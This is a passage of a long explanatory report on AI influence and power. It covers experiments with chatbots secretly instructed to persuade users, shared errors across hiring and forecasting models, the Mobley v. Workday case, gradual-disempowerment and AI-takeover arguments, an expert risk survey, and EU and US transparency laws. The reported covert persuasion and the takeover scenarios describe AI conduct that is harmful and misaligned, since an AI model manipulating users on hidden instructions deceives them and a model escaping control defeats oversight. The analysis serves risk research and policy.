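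One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The assistant raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Passing mentions also had little effect. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings got more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with fewer openings, but their views moved no further. People who received the hidden persuasion also found the assistant slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

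The two experiments differ in who raises the subject. Everyone in the bookshop came to ask about books, so the chatbot could promote one every time. Velez and colleagues found something similar when they paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that had hidden instructions to present it favourably. Views shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and the shift was still 0.10 three weeks later. Few people seem to give a chatbot this opportunity in politics. The researchers cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when people asked for a voting recommendation in only about 0.01 percent of American conversations with Claude. Hidden instructions are therefore probably more dangerous for shoppers, patients and people with relationship problems than for voters.

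Velez and colleagues changed only the system prompt, and only on one issue. A company could also train a model to be more persuasive, or slant it on many issues at once, though this would give outside testers more chances to notice.

An AI writing assistant can shift people's opinions without arguing with them. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with biased autocomplete suggestions. Their attitudes, measured afterwards, moved towards the position the suggestions favoured. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this might work. In a task about social media, an assistant with a positive slant kept suggesting topics such as global connections, while a critical one suggested addiction and bullying, so a writer who accepted a topic also accepted part of the argument for that side.

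It is unclear whether noticing a slant protects people. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans divided a city's budget with advice from an older model, GPT-3.5. After talking to a version with a hidden conservative slant, Democrats moved an average of 5.7 percentage points of the budget away from education. People who recognised the bias were influenced about as much as those who did not. But *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), an experiment with 2,144 people, found that warning people in advance that a chatbot might be biased made it less persuasive. The second study provides stronger evidence on this point because it assigned the warnings at random, whereas the first could only compare people who happened to notice the bias with people who did not.

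Software that looks for manipulation does not yet solve the problem. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask a chatbot for everyday advice, and in many cases the chatbot had a hidden aim. They then applied several existing methods for detecting manipulative or persuasive language to the conversations. The best method's scores had a correlation of only 0.14 with how much people's beliefs had changed, and the other methods' scores had almost none. Manipulative language does not always affect people's beliefs, and a quiet suggestion can change them a lot.

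### When it makes sense to defer

Following a better-informed adviser is often sensible. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer will probably understand her lease better after asking an assistant about it, and refusing its help would not give her any independence worth having. Persuasion can also make beliefs more accurate. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, an effect that is empowering by Sharma and colleagues' definition.

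This reply works if the adviser knows more and has no hidden reason to mislead. An assistant may be far better informed than its user about leases or drug interactions, but she knows more about her husband. Yet in the Claude study, potentially distorted beliefs were most often about other people's thoughts and feelings, so users were deferring to the assistant where they had the least reason to.

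Users have no easy way to check for hidden motives. If they see only a friendly paragraph recommending a book, they cannot tell whether the chatbot chose it for them or for a sponsor. One test, which Salvi and colleagues used, is to reveal the chatbot's instructions afterwards and ask people whether they still accept the advice. Similarly, a patient who learns that her doctor recommended a drug because it works will keep taking it, but she may well reconsider if she learns that the manufacturer paid him.

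*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares chatbots' influence on political opinions with that of deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens receive balanced information, discuss an issue and then give their views. If a chatbot moves people in the same direction as deliberation does, it is more likely to be informing them than manipulating them. The chatbots tested, which had no instructions to persuade, generally passed. This is reassuring about ordinary use, although somebody has to choose the balanced information for a deliberative poll.

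A simpler test would suit the forest example. Two residents, one who cares most about wildlife and one who cares most about jobs, ask the same assistant whether to support the development. It should give them the same facts about the endangered species but different advice, because their priorities differ. If it recommends the same thing to both, it is probably relying on values that neither of them holds.

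Deferring to an AI assistant also makes more sense if the benefits last. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained conversations with AI, neither of which found clear long-term benefits for people's psychological or social well-being. These trials weaken the case for letting an assistant settle personal questions, though they do not show that people lost their judgement. A longer trial could take the assistant away after a year and test how well people decide without it.

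## Scale: from individual losses to a lasting loss for society

A person who trusts an AI assistant over her own judgement, or who is denied a loan because of a scoring error, suffers an individual loss. Premise 6 is that such losses spread across society and become hard to reverse. "Scale" can mean that a system harms many people, that the same people are rejected everywhere they apply, or that nobody can undo the damage.

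The evidence that these systems harm large numbers of people is already strong. Robodebt wronged hundreds of thousands of Australians, and SCHUFA's new formula probably moved millions of Germans into a lower credit rating class. But harm to many people need not last. Australia ended Robodebt and refunded the debts, although refunds and compensation cannot return the years people spent in debt.

### Ten employers, one mistake

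Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10 percent of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular qualified applicant is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If they all use the same system with the same settings, all ten will reject the same 10 percent of qualified applicants.

The employers make the same number of mistakes either way. If 1,000 qualified people apply to all ten, there will be about 1,000 wrongful rejections. With independent mistakes, about 350 people are never wrongly rejected, and one or two are wrongly rejected five or more times. With a shared system, 100 people are wrongly rejected by all ten employers and the other 900 by none. An auditor who checked the employers one at a time would find a 10 percent error rate everywhere and miss the difference. The error profiles that Cofone and Strandburg propose would not show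 it either, unless someone compared decisions about the same applicant across employers.

The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed this situation in 2021 as algorithmic monoculture, in which many deciders rely on the same system or on systems that make the same errors. In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues named one possible result outcome homogenisation, the tendency of the same people to get a bad result from every decider. One way to measure it is to divide the share of people who fail everywhere by the share who would if mistakes were independent. For two employers that share a system with a 10 percent error rate, this ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.01, or 10.

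Complete independence is an unrealistic standard, because human recruiters share prejudices too. Many distrust a gap in a CV, for example. Fewer than ten different systems would also be enough to help most applicants. If the ten employers used three systems with independent errors, only one qualified applicant in 1,000 would be rejected by all ten.

### Why employers may choose the same system anyway

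Kleinberg and Raghavan's main result is about employers. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises it, a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but produce a worse overall outcome than independent, less precise judgements.

In a small example, two employers each want to hire one of the same three applicants, one of whom is outstanding. Each employer has a recruiter who ranks her first 50 percent of the time, second 30 percent and last 20 percent. A software product ranks her first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and last 20 percent, so it identifies her as the best more often than either recruiter does. A coin toss decides which employer chooses first.

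If both employers use the software, they hire the top two applicants from one ranking. She fails to get a job only when the software ranks her last, so her chance of a job is 80 percent. If both rely on their recruiters, the first employer hires her 50 percent of the time. When it doesn't, the second employer's recruiter picks her if he ranks her first (50 percent) or second behind the person the first employer just hired (half of 30 percent), which adds up to 65 percent. Her total chance is 50 percent plus 65 percent of the remaining 50, or 82.5 percent.

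The table shows one employer's chance of hiring her.

| | Rival relies on its recruiter | Rival uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| Employer relies on its recruiter | 41.25% | 38% |
| Employer uses the software | 47.5% | 40% |

Whatever the rival does, switching to the software improves an employer's chances. But once both have switched, each has a 40 percent chance instead of 41.25 percent. The loss is small, and if the software were better and ranked her last only 10 percent of the time, both employers would do better by sharing it. Monoculture is therefore a drawback to weigh against accuracy, and it is sometimes worth accepting.

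### How often different models make the same mistakes

Having several AI products to choose from helps applicants only if those products fail on different people. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent for random guessing.

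Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did models with the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more of the mistakes they still made, even when they came from different companies.

Random guessing is a rather weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and a class of students would also choose the same ones. Comparing the models with people would better show whether AI has made matters worse. But it is harder to explain by tempting answers alone why a model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87 percent of the time. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public statement of a direct connection between them. An employer who bought both to get a second opinion would have had no easy way to discover that they made the same mistakes.

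The researchers then had 20 models score 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. In a simulated market, every employer advertised the same job and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had chosen at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would have got no interview. If all 20 had used the same model, they would have interviewed the same quarter, and the other 75 percent would have got no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview. Some of them may have been unsuitable, so the 20 percent figure doesn't measure how often the models made the same mistake.

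The results looked better, however, when the researchers simulated hiring rather than just interviews. Each employer had one post to fill, and each applicant could take only one. If ten employers all want the same person, nine of them have to hire somebody else, so a shared model need not reduce the number of people in work. With a shared model, the people who found jobs got ones they liked better on average, because the favourites could choose between offers. A shared model also helped people who could not send many applications. Someone who applied for 30 jobs was about seven times as likely to get one as someone who applied for a single job when selection was random, but only about twice as likely when employers shared a model.

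This defence of monoculture works for jobs because employers have posts to fill. It is harder to apply to credit, because a lender that refuses OQ does not have to lend the money to anyone else. Even with jobs, the people at the bottom of a shared ranking gain nothing from a better average, and they will probably be at the bottom for the next vacancy too if employers keep the same model.

Later studies of forecasting also found that models share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Some of this correlation comes from the events themselves. If three careful forecasters each give something a 10 percent chance and it happens, all three are wrong in the same direction. Some of the answers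 may also have been in the models' training data.

Running more copies of one model adds very little to a forecast. N forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. Ten copies trading in a simulated prediction market were right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for a single copy, a difference well within the margin of error.

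The models that Kim, Garg and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, so their figures may not describe the leading models of late 2026. *Monoculture Robust Learning* notes that, for many tasks, developers can build several models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Someone rejected by one model might therefore have passed another. As a possible remedy, employers could deliberately use different models or, as some researchers suggest for scarce goods, add some chance to the decision.

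### Mobley v. Workday

In the best-known lawsuit about shared hiring software, which is still undecided, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, so if it wrongly screens people out, it could do so at many employers at once.

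A hundred rejections do not prove that this happened. If every job attracts 100 equally good applicants and each employer chooses independently, someone who applies for 100 jobs has a 37 percent chance of being rejected for all of them.

In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed older job applicants to jointly pursue an age discrimination claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed. She also allowed a disability claim by a woman who has asthma and has survived cancer, according to HR Dive. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page. On 10 November Workday asked her to break up the age group and to reject wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, according to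 Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions. It says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. By its count, 112 of the roughly 600 employers in the applicants' statements had enabled any of the three, and applicants reported the same mix of rejection and silence from the employers that had not. If this is right, the case would be a poor example of monoculture, because fewer than one in five of those employers used the disputed features.

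To stay in the group, the applicants must show that the features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority, and the applicants can hardly check, because they do not normally see whether an employer has switched on a feature. They also cannot obtain Workday's own bias tests. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that legal privilege protects this data because the company's lawyers selected it and used the results. Cen and colleagues call this problem the privatization of proof, and here it could decide whether thousands of people can sue together.

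### How a loss of power could become permanent

Employers can correct a shared hiring mistake by changing the software, but some researchers worry that people could lose power and be unable to regain it, because they would no longer have the means to make anyone listen.

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) describe four characteristics that give software more agency, a term they use without implying consciousness. The software works out how to reach a goal, acts without a person in between, behaves as though it were pursuing a measurable target, and plans over long periods. The Dutch tax office's risk model had little agency because it ranked applications and officials did the rest. Software would have much more agency if a tax office told it to cut fraud by a fifth and let it choose whom to investigate and whose payments to stop.

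Chan and colleagues expect such systems to weaken people's ability to make decisions together and to worsen extreme concentrations of power. Power might shift to the few people who run the systems. People might also lose it altogether, because developers do not fully control what these systems do. Chan and colleagues still hold people responsible for the results, much as an employer can be liable for what an employee does.

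*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could lose power without a coup or a sudden jump in AI's abilities. People influence economies and governments deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence because others need them. Companies have to pay their workers, the workers spend the money, and a state that taxes wages has a reason to keep its citizens productive. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy. If AI could do most work more cheaply, people would lose much of both kinds of influence. Uber's drivers, for instance, can bargain by refusing trips only as long as the cars need drivers.

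People might get richer while this happened. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60. The economy then grows tenfold, but the workers' share falls to 10 percent. The same number of workers now receive 100 units, two thirds more than before, but they decide how to spend only a tenth of the economy's income instead of more than half. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If the workers' share fell to 2 percent instead, they would receive only 20 units and might have to compete with AI companies for land and energy. Disempowerment is absolute when people struggle to meet their basic needs even though the economy is rich.

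Governments could tax AI companies and share the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would keep doing so, because a state funded by AI profits has little reason to listen to citizens whose work it does not tax. The companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. A firm that insisted on human decision-makers would lose business to firms that did not. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of human influence.

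Some of these mechanisms are familiar, since firms already copy cheaper rivals and rich companies already lobby governments. Oil states are a partial comparison for governments that don't depend on taxing their citizens' work. Many are undemocratic, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The main step in the argument, that economies will stop needing most people, is a forecast. By the paper's own figures, labour's share of American income has stayed close to 60 percent through more than a century of automation.

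Stead and Hobbs count an outcome as an extreme risk only if AI helps one actor or a small group gain a great deal of power, that actor or group uses the power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

They suggest several ways to meet each condition. A company might gain power by widening its lead in AI or controlling the chips. It might disempower people by controlling what they can find out, or by supplying services that governments cannot do without. A ruler could become entrenched if loyal AI systems carried out his orders, so that he no longer needed the generals and officials who might otherwise remove him.

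The conclusion holds only if every condition is met. Eleven people can choose Anthropic's whole board, which gives them unusual control over an important developer. But they have not disempowered most of the public, and governments can still regulate the company.

| Step in the argument | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| An automated system wrongs hundreds of thousands of people | Observed in Australia |
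| Different models share many of their mistakes | Measured, mostly on older models |
| A shared mistake keeps qualified people out everywhere | Plausible from simulations, in dispute in the Workday case |
| A few companies own most AI computing power | Estimated by Epoch AI |
| Economies and states stop needing most people | Forecast |
| A small group uses AI to disempower a majority | Forecast |
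| Nobody can reverse the result | Forecast |

### What 272 experts expect

Researchers have no past cases to count, so they have asked experts how likely such outcomes are. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 specialists in 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), part of a project based at MIT. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own ratings. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

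The experts each rated the subdomains they knew about, out of the 24 in the AI Risk Repository. For each subdomain, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale harm to something like democracy. They did this twice, first assuming that organisations and governments would carry on as they were, and then assuming that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

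These five risks had the highest average severity when nothing changed.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Under 10% |

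The experts also chose power centralisation second most often when they named their three greatest concerns. It was one of five risks, along with inequality and environmental harm, that stayed above 10 percent even with practical measures. One expert called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to collect its benefits. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey, suggests that safeguards on the models may not be enough for problems like this, and mentions competition policy and labour protections.

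The survey is good evidence that concern about concentrated power is common among people who study AI risks, and that many of them would not expect modest measures to remove it. It cannot show that the true probability is 18 percent, because there is no record of similar cases to test that figure against. The experts also disagreed strongly about the most extreme outcomes, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about its dangers. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme events than superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions.

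The definition of catastrophe is also a problem for premise 6, because it includes damage of $100 billion. That is about 0.1 percent of the world's annual output, and countries recover from much larger losses. An expert who expected a costly but temporary monopoly could have given the same rating as one who expected permanent dictatorship. The 18 percent is therefore not an estimate of Stead and Hobbs's scenario, which requires an entrenched order.

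The fall from 18 to 11 percent also does not measure what any particular policy would achieve, because the survey left "pragmatic" measures almost undefined. One expert may have imagined voluntary testing, and another a law that broke up the largest companies.

### Does more power for AI mean less for people?

The philosopher Adam Bales thinks arguments about human disempowerment often skip a step. His paper *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) examines the case in which AI systems themselves seize power, but its main distinction, between power-to and power-over, also applies to the companies that run them. Power-to is the ability to do many things, while power-over, in Robert Dahl's sense, is power over other people's actions. A scientist who cures cancer and gets rich gains power-to, and so do the patients who recover. A developer whose models can do more also gains power-to, but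 showing that other people have lost anything takes a further argument.

Bales distinguishes three possible losses. AI might dominate people by holding illegitimate power over them, stop them from building a decent everyday life, or deprive humanity of its influence over where civilisation goes. People can suffer one of these losses without the others. For example, the workers in the growing economy above live better than before but have less say in how it develops.

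Bales also finds gaps in the argument that AI would control people by force. A weak system could not do it, and a very strong one might have no reason to, because it would not need human labour and human resistance would not threaten it. The argument works best for systems in between, and he is unsure whether that range exists. Even within that range, trade could take fewer resources than force, as it often does between countries, and people could ally with some AI systems against others. He concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting it is speculative.

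These objections weaken the claim that capable AI would inevitably subjugate people. They weaken the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* less, because it does not depend on force. In that argument, the danger begins when nobody needs human labour, and Bales accepts that this would also remove a reason not to harm people. He also notes that one party can gain resources by leaving less for others, as happens with land. Trade can also give one party power over another, as when Uber gained power over its drivers by making them offers that many had little choice but to accept.

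### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. On their view, a model's abilities can improve quickly while organisations take years to change how they work, which gives courts, regulators and professions time to adapt and means people can remain in control.

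Several cases fit this view. SCHUFA replaced a formula it had kept secret, a Texas judge protected teachers from an unexplained score, and Australia refunded Robodebt's victims. The institutions were slow, but they did change, much as Harold Innis would have expected.

The opposing cases concern whether institutions can keep up. The EU has postponed most of its rules for high-risk AI, and most member states missed the deadline for protecting platform workers. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people free to move to more complex ones, but AI may be able to do those too. Slow adoption would not rebut their argument, because people can lose influence gradually, but it would give them more time to notice and respond if they still had the votes, income and bargaining power to do so.

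### Rivals as a safeguard

Competition makes it harder for a single company or country to gain lasting control. The best Chinese models have stayed close to the best American ones, and businesses can keep using models they have downloaded. As long as rivals stay this close, Stead and Hobbs's first condition is hard to meet globally.

They answer that the rivalry might end. If a developer used its AI to build better AI faster than others could, its lead would grow, and challengers who once forced leaders out might fall too far behind. This is a forecast, but the possibility means that today's close race cannot settle the matter.

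Competition also has drawbacks. The experts in the MIT survey ranked competition between developers among the five most severe risks, since it can push developers to release unsafe systems. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition drives firms to replace people even when their managers would rather not. Competition also does little for an applicant if every developer's model rejects her for the same bad reason.

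The same is true of rivalry between states. Two governments could each use AI to do without the cooperation of their own soldiers, officials and taxpayers. Each would limit what the other could do abroad, but would not protect the other's citizens from their own government.

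## What trust frameworks require under transparency

Where rivalry gives people little protection, they depend on rules for the companies and governments that use AI on them. Nearly every set of such rules requires transparency, and according to premise 7, transparency would prevent or reduce the losses. Whether this is plausible depends partly on who must disclose what to whom, because a bank, a regulator and a rejected applicant can do very different things with the same document.

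### What the voluntary frameworks ask for

Transparency is easy to confuse with explainability, accountability and contestability. Take the loan applicant who scored 54 points when she needed 60. Her lender is transparent if it publishes its points table, and it has explained its decision if it tells her that £3,000 of debt cost her 12 points. Suppose the debt belongs to a stranger with the same name. The lender is accountable if it has to answer for the mistake, for instance to a regulator that can fine it. The decision is contestable if she can get the debt removed and her application reconsidered. A lender could publish its table, explain its decision and pay a fine without reconsidering her application.

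The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019, make transparency one of seven requirements and divide it into three parts. Traceability means documenting the data and methods behind a system's decisions, so that people can later work out why a decision was wrong. Explainability means being able to explain both the technical process and the human choices around it. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, and what it can and cannot do. The guidelines put audits and redress under accountability, and the ability to contest a decision under fairness.

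Under the guidelines, organisations should also explain why they use a system and how far it shapes their decisions, which the experts called business model transparency. To follow them, Uber would have had to explain to its drivers why it began setting fares and pay separately, which a list of the software's inputs would not show.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. One principle covers both transparency and explainability. Under it, people should get plain information about the data, factors and logic behind an output "where feasible and useful", and people harmed by an output should get information that lets them challenge it. This links disclosure to contestability more closely than the EU guidelines do. But a lender could satisfy the principle by giving the woman everything she needed to prove its mistake, even if it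 then ignored her letter.

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the American standards agency NIST, groups the terms differently, pairing "accountable and transparent" and keeping "explainable and interpretable" separate. Transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability concerns how it reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it reached that decision and what the result means for people. NIST notes that a transparent system may still be inaccurate or unfair. The framework mentions appeals, but mainly as feedback that an organisation should use when it evaluates its system.

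ISO, the international standards body, gives companies the most discretion. Auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI, which includes documentation for users, a channel for outsiders to report problems and a plan for communicating incidents. ISO's vocabulary for AI defines a transparent system as one about which "appropriate information" is available to "relevant stakeholders". The company largely decides what is appropriate and who is relevant. Under this definition, SCHUFA could have argued that a broad description of its old method was enough for a consumer like OQ. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 12792, classifies the information that different audiences might want, which helps a company that has already decided to be open.

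When a framework puts several properties under one heading, an organisation can claim to meet the whole heading by doing only the easiest part. Publishing a document is nearly always easier than reopening a decision.

### The EU AI Act's duties and dates

The AI Act is binding, and its duties differ by audience. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit and education. Developers must give deployers instructions for these systems, and the European Commission's *Article 13* lists twelve kinds of information the instructions must contain. They include the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, known circumstances that could endanger people's rights, and the measures for human oversight. Half of the twelve apply only "where applicable", "when appropriate" or under a similar condition. One of these conditional items is how well the system works for particular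 groups, which Cofone and Strandburg would have every organisation publish.

A rule like Article 13 in American law would have helped in Houston by requiring SAS to disclose the accuracy of its scores to the school district.

The person being assessed gets much less information than the deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them, and employers must tell workers and their representatives before using one. According to an explanatory recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the notice should also include the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation. So a bank would receive up to twelve kinds of information about a credit score, while the applicant would get a notice and could then ask for more.

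Neither duty applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The official reasons are that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Both are real problems. For example, a developer cannot easily prove that it meets an unfinished standard.

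The same regulation clarifies an exemption that could outlast the delay. If a developer puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, the rules cover it only once its design changes significantly. A bank could start using a scoring system in November 2027 and never have to give its applicants a notice under the Act, as long as the design didn't change significantly. It is unclear whether retraining the model every few weeks would count as such a change. The exemption is not open-ended for systems intended for public authorities, whose developers and deployers have until August 2030 to comply.

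According to the European Commission's *Article 50*, people who interact directly with AI have had some protection since 2 August 2026, when the article took effect. Developers must make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. Organisations must label deepfakes and tell people when software is reading their emotions or sorting them by their bodies or faces. Publishers must label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Developers must also add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, and the deadline for systems already on sale was 2 December 2026.

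Article 50 requires that people be told when a machine is answering them, but not whose instructions it is following. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment, for example, shoppers could not learn which books the chatbot was promoting just from knowing that they were using one.

The rules for foundation models, which the Act calls general-purpose models, have applied the longest. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* dates them from 2 August 2025, although models that were already on the market have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires three sets of information:

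- **For regulators, on request:** documents on how the developer trained and tested the model, which officials must keep confidential.
- **For firms that build on the model:** enough to understand what it can and cannot do, subject to trade secrets.
- **For everyone:** a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used in training.

Developers of free, open-source models need only publish the summary and follow a copyright policy, unless their models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risks. The Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026.

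### California and New York

The American state laws address catastrophic risks. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a similar Illinois law will follow by the end of 2027. Both SB 53 and RAISE apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a report on each new model, though California lets them redact trade secrets and security details. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties, including publishing a framework that describes how they manage severe risks.

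Developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. These deadlines would probably not have applied to OpenAI's Medicare breach, because it injured nobody. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), New York defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A scheme like Robodebt, run on a frontier model, would probably not qualify either, however many people it wrongly billed.

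New York and California both exempt developers' incident reports from their public records laws. Officials may have good reason to withhold details of a new weapon or security flaw, but the exemption covers the whole report, so a journalist could not use a records request to find out how long the company waited to report the incident.

Even regulators learn less than the laws may suggest. Kwon and Casper point out that the risk summaries regulators get about internal models need not include the test data. Charnock and colleagues add that SB 53, California's law, does not specify what a summary must contain about these models. Neither California nor New York defines how "extensively" a company must use a model internally before the rules apply. New York's register will show officials which large developers exist, but not which models they run in-house. California has no such register, but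 it protects whistleblowers, which New York's RAISE Act does not.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument is reasonable for unfamiliar dangers such as AI-designed weapons, but less convincing for credit scores, because since the 1970s American lenders have had to give people specific reasons for refusing them credit.

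New York is preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. The state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Chip Dispatch puts the maximum fine at $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations.

### Who must be told what

The table sets out the duties by audience. The last column covers both states, though New York's rules do not start until January.

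| Audience | What the EU AI Act requires | In force in December 2026? | What SB 53 and RAISE require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision subject | Notice of a high-risk system, and an explanation on request | No | Nothing specific |
| User | Notice that they are dealing with AI, and labels on deepfakes | Yes | Nothing specific |
| Deployer | Instructions on purpose, accuracy, risks and oversight | No | Nothing specific |
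| Firm building on a model | The model's capabilities and limits | Yes | Nothing specific |
| Regulator | Technical documents on models and high-risk systems | For models only | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use |
| Independent researcher | Nothing specific | No such duty | Nothing specific |
| Public | Summary of training content, and a register of high-risk systems | Summary only, in practice | Safety frameworks and model reports |

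Under the AI Act's duties now in force, regulators and firms that build on models get the most detailed information, while a user may get a single sentence. Someone refused a loan gets nothing from the Act's rules on high-risk systems and has to rely on older data-protection law, including the right to an explanation, which OQ's and CK's cases strengthened.

A regulator with a lender's records can see that the lender wrongly refuses one group more often than others, a pattern that no single applicant could find. Most people would also rather have a competent official read a technical file than read it themselves. But the institution that receives the information may not share the applicant's interests. A bank that learns its scoring system's error rate has more reason to reduce defaults than to look for good customers it turned away. Article 13 does not require the bank to tell those customers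 the error rate.

The AI Act's most surprising omission is independent researchers, who could check what developers tell everyone else. The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, gives approved researchers access to data from the largest online platforms so that they can study risks to society. The AI Act has no equivalent for universities or journalists who want to test a model or a credit score.

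The July 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act slightly reduced what developers must disclose to the public. A developer whose system falls into a high-risk area can decide that it poses no significant risk, but must then register it in an EU database. The original Act required the entry to include a short summary of the grounds for that decision, and the amendments removed this requirement. Regulators can still ask for the full assessment. According to the European Union, the change makes registration simpler and more proportionate, and it will save developers some work. It also means that a rejected job applicant could find the hiring software in the database without learning why its developer thought the strict rules should not apply.

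### Whether an imbalance of power counts as a harm

None of these frameworks requires organisations to address power over people for its own sake, though some mention it. The EU expert group asked organisations to pay particular attention to situations with "asymmetries of power or information", such as those between employers and workers, but did not ask them to reduce the asymmetry. NIST's list of possible harms includes damage to civil liberties, economic opportunity and democratic participation, but not one party gaining power over another.

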